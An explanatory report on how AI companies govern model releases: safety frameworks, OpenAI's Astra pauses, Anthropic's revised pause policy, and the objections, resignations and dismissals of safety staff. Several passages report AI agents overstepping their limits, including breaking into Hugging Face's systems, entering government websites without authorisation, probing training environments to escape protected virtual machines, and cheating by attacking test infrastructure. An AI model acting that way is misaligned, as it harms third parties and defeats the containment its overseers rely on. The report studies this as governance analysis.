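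A real test would be expensive, because Anthropic had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments falling due in the year after September 2026, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If the trust's directors held back a flagship model, executives would tell them the company needed the revenue, suppliers would remind them of its bills, and employees would complain that their shares were falling. OpenAI's directors faced similar pressure for five days in 2023. Anthropic's structure would let its directors keep their seats longer than that, especially if they gave staff convincing reasons for the delay.

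## Company release rules and the people who apply them

Company staff judge a new model against the company's safety framework before it reaches OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's directors. A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards and when work must stop. The research group METR first proposed such policies, and twelve companies had published one by late 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists recurring features, including conditions for halting development, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decisions under the company's rules and can also change them.

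### From a capability threshold to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research so that AI improves itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

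Staff test each new frontier model before release, using a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. A score above a preset level is a sign that the model may have crossed a threshold, and experts can then investigate further. The results go into a Capabilities Report.

A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI might monitor users, give access only to people it trusts, or train the model to refuse certain requests. Staff describe these safeguards, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report.

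OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews both reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk.

Each step leaves room for judgement. Suppose Harrow adopts the same rules and tests a model on 20 well-defended systems, and the model breaks into seven without help. The threshold is "many" systems, with no number given, so Harrow's advisory group must decide whether seven is many. It decides that it is, and recommends a six-week delay to build better filters. Ms Vale, as chief executive, can accept the advice or release the model on Monday. The procedure doesn't stop her, but it has produced two reports and a written recommendation that show she was warned.

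OpenAI's framework applies only to harm that kills or seriously injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It probably wouldn't cover Ms Vale's overnight deletion of the sentence about drug doses, or an edit like the one that made Grok talk about "white genocide". OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 and now handles political manipulation through its Model Spec and usage policies. Many changes that an owner might order for personal or political reasons would therefore never reach the advisory group.

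### Who decides and who can change the rules

The Safety Advisory Group has no veto. The chief executive or his delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. The framework lets leadership decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". But the group is entitled to receive reports before a release, so it is better placed than a head of safety who is informed only if someone chooses to call.

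OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision or order a different course, and the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Changes to the framework go through the same process as releases. The advisory group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or his delegate decides.

The table compares six companies. OpenAI's row is based on the April 2025 framework, and the other rows are based on the companies' 2025 documents. The fourth column also reflects who controls each company.

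| | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who can amend the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board; Safety and Security Committee for releases | Chief executive or delegate |
| Anthropic | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Board, after consulting the trust |
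| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | Google's senior management | Not specified |
| Meta | Research, product and review teams | A leadership team | Mark Zuckerberg | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executives responsible for AI governance, or delegates | Chief executive and board | Company management, after review by its chief responsible AI officer |
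| xAI | Employees responsible for particular risks | Not specified | Elon Musk | Not specified |

Anthropic's arrangement gives its chief executive less freedom than OpenAI's does, because a second person must share release decisions and the board must approve changes to the rules. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to Jared Kaplan, a founder who also has a say over the founders' controlling vote. That would make him harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but he is less independent of the other founders than an outsider would be.

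The names in the second and third columns matter less at Meta and xAI, because Zuckerberg and Musk can replace whoever makes the decision, and no framework limits their voting power.

### How the frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, scored all twelve frameworks. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. The researchers published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

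Anthropic came first with 34% overall, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The paper also calculates what a company would score if it copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion. For instance, if one company had only a risk officer and another had only auditors, each might score 50%, while a company with both would score 100%.

| | Median company | Best practices combined |
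|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap was widest for governance, so companies could improve most there by adopting what others had already promised. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

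Most companies also used vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. OpenAI's framework is clearer than most on this point, but it gives the decision to the chief executive, so a company can score well on clarity without limiting the person in charge.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and gave credit for including a practice rather than doing it well. A company with detailed written rules and managers who are afraid to enforce them could therefore score well. The standard is also partly their own, because co-author Siméon Campos led the earlier paper that proposed it. The low scores are still informative, because outsiders can't hold a company to commitments it hasn't made.

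### The Astra pauses

In early August 2026, OpenAI tested Astra, an unreleased model. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). No earlier OpenAI model had been rated above High. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, such as isolated testing and restricted network access. Constantin's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily.

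OpenAI had also paused some training for a different reason, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, and it may use tools that reach other computers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" from rebuilding the research systems. New monitoring alone required extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored activity used.

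The largest run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI formally rated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. During testing, the model had found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. It had also broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the underlying computer.

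OpenAI's evidence for the safeguards was substantial but incomplete. In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Filters and monitoring would have had to catch the remaining 8.5%. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of tests with its normal safeguards switched off, and Astra never did. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but sets no pass mark, so OpenAI's leaders had to decide whether these results were good enough.

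OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The company had planned to start by giving only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI continued some work on Astra under its new controls throughout August. It could argue that the duty to halt began only when it formally rated the model Critical on 1 September, and that by then it had specified the controls. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra until it had a complete standard, because it already considered a Critical rating possible on 7 August.

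OpenAI wrote the standard while it was deciding whether Astra met it. The April 2025 framework contained no safeguards for Critical models because OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level, but it had not done so when it released Astra. Not For Private Gain criticised the company for improvising its controls "at the moment of need". In OpenAI's partial defence, controls written in 2025 would not have reflected the Hugging Face incident. But a company writing requirements under pressure to release a finished model may be tempted to require only what it can deliver quickly.

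### A release held back

On 28 September, OpenAI announced it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra for now. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), the company's researchers had raised these concerns. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation.

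This is good evidence that staff concerns can stop a release. It is not a very hard test, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for less than four weeks. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due at the White House and Altman was to speak at OpenAI's annual developer conference. The timing gave OpenAI a reason to publicise the delay but doesn't show that the concerns were false.

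By 23 October, OpenAI said it had strengthened its defences and resumed frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company's own models had probed the new training environment and found ways to escape protected virtual machines and reach the internet. By mid-November, the public had access to a later version of the held-back model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

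| Date in 2026 | Decision | Rule or standard OpenAI gave | Who explained it publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Pause reinforcement learning on the latest models for two weeks | No framework rule, only the need for stronger safeguards | The company |
| 7 August | Pause Astra work that lacks stricter controls | Possible Critical capability under the framework | The company |
| 28 August | Restart the largest run | New safety and security requirements for training | The company |
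| 3 September | Release GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | The company |
| Week before 28 September | Pause training of the most advanced models | Confidence in "additional safeguards" | The company |
| 28 September | Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | An unspecified "bar" for safety and alignment | Saachi Jain |

OpenAI didn't identify in its announcements who made any of these decisions. Under the framework, the chief executive or his delegate would have decided on the releases, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The group may have recommended each pause and leadership agreed, or Altman may have ordered one before the group met. If OpenAI published the group's recommendation alongside each decision, readers could see whether he ever went against its advice.

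OpenAI also took several of the most cautious steps without relying on a specific rule. Its Preparedness Framework covers dangerous capabilities well but has little on containing an experimental model during training. On the day it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company said it was working on a framework to make this a rule. Its *Safety* news page listed no revised Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November.

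### Anthropic's revised pause commitment

In February 2026, before that summer's incidents, Anthropic dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to unilaterally pause training if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds a published roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk.

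Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do research on the most capable models. This is a serious argument, especially when several competitors are close behind. But it applies most strongly when the danger is greatest, because a model dangerous enough to justify a pause is probably also valuable to competitors. A promise to pause unless competitors continue would therefore give outsiders little assurance.

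Changing Anthropic's policy required the board's approval and consultation with the trust, a stronger safeguard than OpenAI's. This requirement prevents a chief executive from weakening the rules alone, but not with the directors' agreement.

Anthropic paused some work that summer after incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions. It stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). One of the incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains that Anthropic's models had not technically escaped, because someone had accidentally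 given them internet access.

A company can evidently pause without having promised to. But these pauses were short and partial, and Anthropic's main competitor was pausing too, so they don't show what Anthropic would do if it needed to stop for six months while OpenAI carried on.

OpenAI's own rules already took competitors into account. Under the original framework, the company would not release a model it rated above "medium" risk. The April 2025 version allowed it to release more dangerous models with adequate safeguards, and to relax those safeguards if another developer released a comparable model without them. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the revision, and that some were glad OpenAI had published an update at all.

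If another developer releases a model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI can relax its own only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and it remains more protective than the other developer. If OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and those on a competitor's similar model block 60%, the last condition would let OpenAI go down to 61%, although the first might not. If every company adopted the same clause, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues warned about this kind of collective weakening.

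### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said the model was OpenAI's first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that level against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety work. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

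OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and the Safety Advisory Group's judgement suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said the safety report published with the model clarified it. The company also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

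The framework's text partly supports each side. Its table mentions long-range autonomy in the column describing the risk, but the next column requires the safeguards without repeating that condition. OpenAI's reading is plausible because a safeguard is normally meant for the risk described beside it. But a company that meant to attach a condition should have written it into the requirement. "It doesn't look ambiguous to me," said Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode. The requirement also refers to large-scale use inside OpenAI, which complicates the charge about a public release.

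OpenAI interpreted the rule for itself and published its interpretation only when it released the model. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that OpenAI should at least have settled the ambiguity before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so it is still unclear whether OpenAI broke the law.

### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026, three months after the complaint, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under California's law and as a public summary for the EU. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond what the law requires. A reasonable argument for this division is that a company may be more willing to set ambitious goals if it doesn't risk a fine each time it falls short.

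But the newer document omits some of the stronger commitments. Not For Private Gain points out that the document does not require OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model and applies mainly to models released outside the company. OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside experts' views. If someone repeated the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint today, OpenAI could reply that the disputed safeguards appear only in its voluntary rules.

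The Frontier Governance Framework is broader in other respects. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the older document's thousands of deaths. It also includes "harmful manipulation", such as using a model to influence elections or public opinion. That might cover an owner who turned a chatbot into a political campaign tool, but OpenAI calls this part exploratory and has set no thresholds for it.

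### Changing the rules instead of breaking them

Suppose Harrow's framework requires a delay and Ms Vale doesn't want one. She can overrule her advisers, decide that the threshold doesn't apply, or change the rule. Changing the rule is safest for her because the release then complies with the rules in force. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why, which makes it hard to tell whether a change was a sensible correction or just convenient for the company.

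Companies need to be able to revise their frameworks because testing methods improve and new dangers appear. A rule that made sense in 2023 may waste effort or miss a risk in 2026. The investigators of the Columbia accident wanted someone outside the shuttle programme to grant NASA's waivers, but did not recommend abolishing them. Most AI companies have no equivalent independent approver for changes to their safety rules.

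California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Each company still chooses most of its framework's content. Johnston described the law as requiring little more than a voluntary safety plan that a company may change as needed, provided it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

The law therefore makes it riskier to break a rule secretly than to weaken it openly. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a delay would cost Harrow $50 million in sales, Ms Vale might think a single fine is cheaper than the delay, though several violations or a public investigation would cost more than one fine.

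A company can also publish a rule change after it has released a model under the new rule. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, with reasons, within 30 days. A company on that schedule could amend a rule on 1 March, release a model on 5 March and publish the amendment on 30 March. Until then, outsiders would be judging the release against the old rule.

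The EU's code of practice sets more requirements for a framework's content. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. A signatory can rewrite its thresholds but must keep every required part to comply with the code. OpenAI says it will also reassess a model covered by the EU rules if a serious incident undermines its earlier judgement that the risks were acceptable, and will decide every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report.

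The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, but they can choose another way to show that they do. For signatories, the code's effect depends largely on how closely the AI Office reads what they submit. Officials can more easily check whether a company has defined an unacceptable level of risk than whether its newest model exceeds that level.

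Neither California nor the EU requires companies to get outside approval before amending their rules. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the company presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which doesn't give the committee a right to reject them. The committee's power to halt a release comes from OpenAI's agreement with California, so Altman can't remove it by rewriting either framework.

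## Safety staff: objection, resignation and whistleblowing

OpenAI can dismiss the people who test its models, although Altman can't cancel the company's agreement with California. None of the leading American developers' safety frameworks gives a safety team a veto. Safety staff can still run tests, write up the results, refuse to sign, appeal to someone more senior, resign or go public. How much this achieves depends largely on who controls the computers they need and how hard the staff would be to replace.

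### What staff can do without a veto

Testing means trying to make a model do something dangerous before the public can, and measuring how often it does. The other steps depend on it, because managers can easily dismiss a worry without test results. Tests need computing power, so whoever allocates the computers decides how much the team can find out. Suppose Harrow's safety team wants to run 3,000 tests that each occupy a server for two hours. With 50 servers, it would finish in five days. If managers lend it only five, it will have run 1,260 tests, or 42%, when the model goes on sale three weeks later. The team will have no results for most of the dangers it meant to check, even though nobody forbade any of the tests.

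A written finding is most useful if it makes a clear recommendation and reaches the decision-maker before the decision. It can also matter years later, as Meta's internal messages about companion chatbots did when New Mexico sued. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that if a company logs an objection only after the decision, the record shows that someone heard it but not that it could have changed anything. They would keep objectors' names out of the public summary so that junior staff could object without being penalized.

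Staff who refuse to sign withhold an approval that the company's procedure calls for. If a manager can sign instead, the refusal only records the disagreement. On a Toyota assembly line, any worker can pull a cord that stops the whole factory, and nobody may punish them for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the same protection for anyone at an AI company who says no. A safety researcher at Harrow has no comparable power to stop work and no protection from punishment for refusing.

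An appeal takes an objection past a manager to the chief executive, the board or a committee. It works best when the person who hears it can stop the disputed action and doesn't owe their job to whoever ordered it. OpenAI staff can write to the company's Safety and Security Committee. At Harrow, every appeal ends with Ms Vale or with directors she can replace.

Resignation harms a company most when it can't easily replace the person. Few people have experience testing the most capable models, and competitors are keen to hire them. Leaving can also be expensive for the employee, who may lose unvested shares (those she hasn't yet worked long enough to keep).

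Going public means telling the press or the public what the company wants to keep private. It can bring in regulators and customers, whom the owner can't fire. But a researcher who has promised confidentiality often can't publish her best evidence, and she can rarely keep her job afterwards. Whistleblowing is narrower than going public. It means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, and the law protects some of these reports.

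### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only computing power OpenAI had already secured. If that was 100 units, the company owed the team 20, or five a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company then used 200 units the following year, the team's five would be 2.5% of the total.

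Sutskever and Leike announced in mid-May 2024 that they were leaving. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported, citing unnamed people, that the team never received its promised share of computing power and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

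OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its remaining members into other research groups, saying this would integrate safety more deeply into its research. Altman replied to Leike, agreeing with him and saying that OpenAI had a lot more to do. There is a reasonable case for putting safety researchers alongside the people who build the models, since they may learn of problems sooner. But the change removed a team with its own leaders and its own claim on computing power, and no one outside management could make OpenAI keep its promise.

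In the same week, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused to sign. He estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained the provision. He may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI dropped the terms within days and released most former employees from the promises they had already made.

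The terms were a serious obstacle to oversight because they applied when an employee no longer had a job to lose. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to abandon such agreements and set up anonymous ways to report risks.

### Resignations in 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions, but he did not name a decision he opposed. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to test advertising in ChatGPT, and the company went ahead with the tests.

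The most widely read resignation came on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pre-training, left Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

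Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest. That makes it hard to accuse him of promoting the company, although he kept his shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared for the future because "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He was warning about where the industry was going and did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular rule, though headlines called him a whistleblower.

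Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, wrote, speaking for himself, that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, disagreeing with Coxon about whether a worried researcher should keep working there.

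Within days, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people by then, so they may have added to the pressure. They were not the only cause, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some work that summer after their models broke into other organisations' systems.

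### The dismissal of an executive who opposed adult mode

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT write erotica. She had told colleagues she doubted the company could keep teenagers from using it.

OpenAI said it had dismissed Beiermeister for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the complaint and the investigation. An employee can be right about a product and still have mistreated a colleague, and a company can use a genuine complaint as an excuse to remove a critic.

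In March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put adult mode on hold indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. Staff objections seem to have helped change the decision, but it is hard to separate their influence from that of the investors. OpenAI's later delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example, because Associated Press attributed it to concerns among the company's researchers.

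### The three dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a program manager who had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

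OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After they published their letter on 8 October, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns (relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). OpenAI also described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini but did not disclose the specific violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

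The three gave their own accounts of what happened:

| | Reason or suspicion, as the employee describes it | Employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, which he says OpenAI told him verbally | "Talking to METR was my job," and policies for the investigation were still changing |
| Wang | She had access to an executive's email | The company had given it to her for recruiting, and IT had not removed it when she asked |
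| Balesni | Contact with other companies about keeping models possible to monitor | Board members and senior executives knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details |

Korbak and colleagues add that Wang once opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes. They deny leaking details of Astra's design to the news site The Information, and say nobody ever asked them about a rumour concerning a board-level memo.

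Both sides could be partly right, since Korbak could have shared more with METR than OpenAI's lawyers wanted while believing that his job required it. The written policy on the day he shared the information, and the company's treatment of other staff who did the same thing, would be better evidence than either side's description. OpenAI could publish the policy without revealing what he told METR.

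The effect on their colleagues depends only partly on who was right. If staff can't tell which conversations with outsiders are allowed, the cautious ones will have fewer of them. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out the rules clearly. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes more broadly that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. At the end of the month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

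OpenAI was also losing safety staff for other reasons. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the break-in at Hugging Face. No public evidence connects the two events, but losing experienced staff leaves a company with fewer people who might recognise a warning.

### Former employees on safety at xAI

In February 2026, The Verge quoted a former xAI employee who said "safety is a dead org" at the company. Another said Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as a form of censorship. The Verge did not name them, so readers can't judge what they could have seen. Musk thinks that safety is everyone's job at his companies, and that separate safety departments have no power and exist to reassure outsiders.

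Musk has a point about safety departments without power, but making safety everyone's job doesn't give anyone the time to test a model or the standing to object to it. If he wants a release on Monday, an engineer with other work to finish is poorly placed to argue for another month of tests.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank, sued xAI and SpaceX under his own name in a California court in June 2026, days before SpaceX listed on the stock market (Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026)). Kim had left xAI in September 2025. He alleges that the company fired him for repeatedly complaining that it was neglecting safety (Сизов's *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (2026)). He feared that Grok would encourage discrimination and help people learn about weapons of mass destruction.

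Kim says he worked on reassessing Grok's political bias after it praised Hitler in July 2025. If so, xAI gave him this work after the incident and parted with him about two months later. The timing doesn't prove retaliation, and a court would have to look at his performance and what his managers wrote. He repeated his concerns to the New York City Council in October (Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*). The case could produce the first sworn evidence about how xAI handled an employee's objections to Grok.

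### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 has protected whistleblowing by some AI safety staff since January 2026. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, at developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company may not punish them for a protected report or make them sign a contract that forbids such reports.

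SB 53 protects an employee's report only if she has reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's requirements or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If the employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

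Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and tell officers and directors about reports every quarter. The channel could help an employee like the one who noticed OpenAI's agents using an unauthorised message board in May 2026, because the directors would hear about the problem without relying on her manager to tell them.

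The European Union's protection is broader. Its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| | SB 53 | EU rules | Grassley's 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Employees, contractors, former staff and others with a work connection | Employees and contractors |
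| What they may report | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | AI security flaws, legal violations and serious dangers |
| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers or colleagues who can investigate | The employer, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Federal authorities, Congress or managers |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets safety duties similar to California's but has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general labour law.

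SB 53 would probably have done little for the best-known objectors of 2026. Coxon worked on pre-training, so he may not count as a covered employee, and the law does not protect posts on X. Korbak worked on safety, but the law does not protect reports to METR. Either could have written to the attorney general instead, if he had evidence of a danger large enough to qualify.

Most changes an owner might order also fall outside it. Ms Vale's deletion of the sentence about drug doses could hurt many people one at a time without coming near the threshold for a single incident. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to a government agency or a manager. Harrow's engineer could rely on that law only if she reasonably believed the edit was illegal.

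Companies' own policies can go further than the law. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over non-disparagement. The Future of Life Institute's safety index of July 2025 found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it assessed to have published its full whistleblowing policy. SB 53 requires large developers to have an internal channel but does not require them to publish the policy behind it. Publication lets a worried employee read the terms without first asking a manager for them.

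### Whether resignation is a weak check

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation gets worse, the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Those who remain complain less, so the organisation may get worse faster. Suppose four of the ten people on Harrow's safety team think a new model is unsafe, and all four resign. The team's next report is unanimous because the people who objected have gone. Ms Vale's managers then choose the replacements, who know why the four left.

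Hubinger's choice makes sense on this view. He can still read test results, argue with Amodei and notice if the company drops a safeguard, while Coxon can't. But Hubinger's influence partly depends on the company believing he might leave. If his managers were sure he would stay whatever they did, they could ignore him with less risk.

A company has more difficulty coping when many staff leave at once. If eight of Harrow's ten testers left together, the company might be unable to run the tests in its own safety framework. California requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so Harrow would have to wait, hire help quickly or amend its framework. But each tester may be willing to leave only if the others do, and a company can break up the group by persuading two or three to stay. A joint letter helps if it commits each signer to leave only once enough others have signed.

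In November 2023, OpenAI employees threatened to leave in a letter that helped reverse the board's decision to dismiss Altman. This is the clearest precedent for such a threat being decisive. No comparable threat by safety staff is known to have stopped a release. The group that left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 did not stop OpenAI either. They created a company with stronger formal checks on its leaders, but Coxon described that company as racing OpenAI towards superintelligence.

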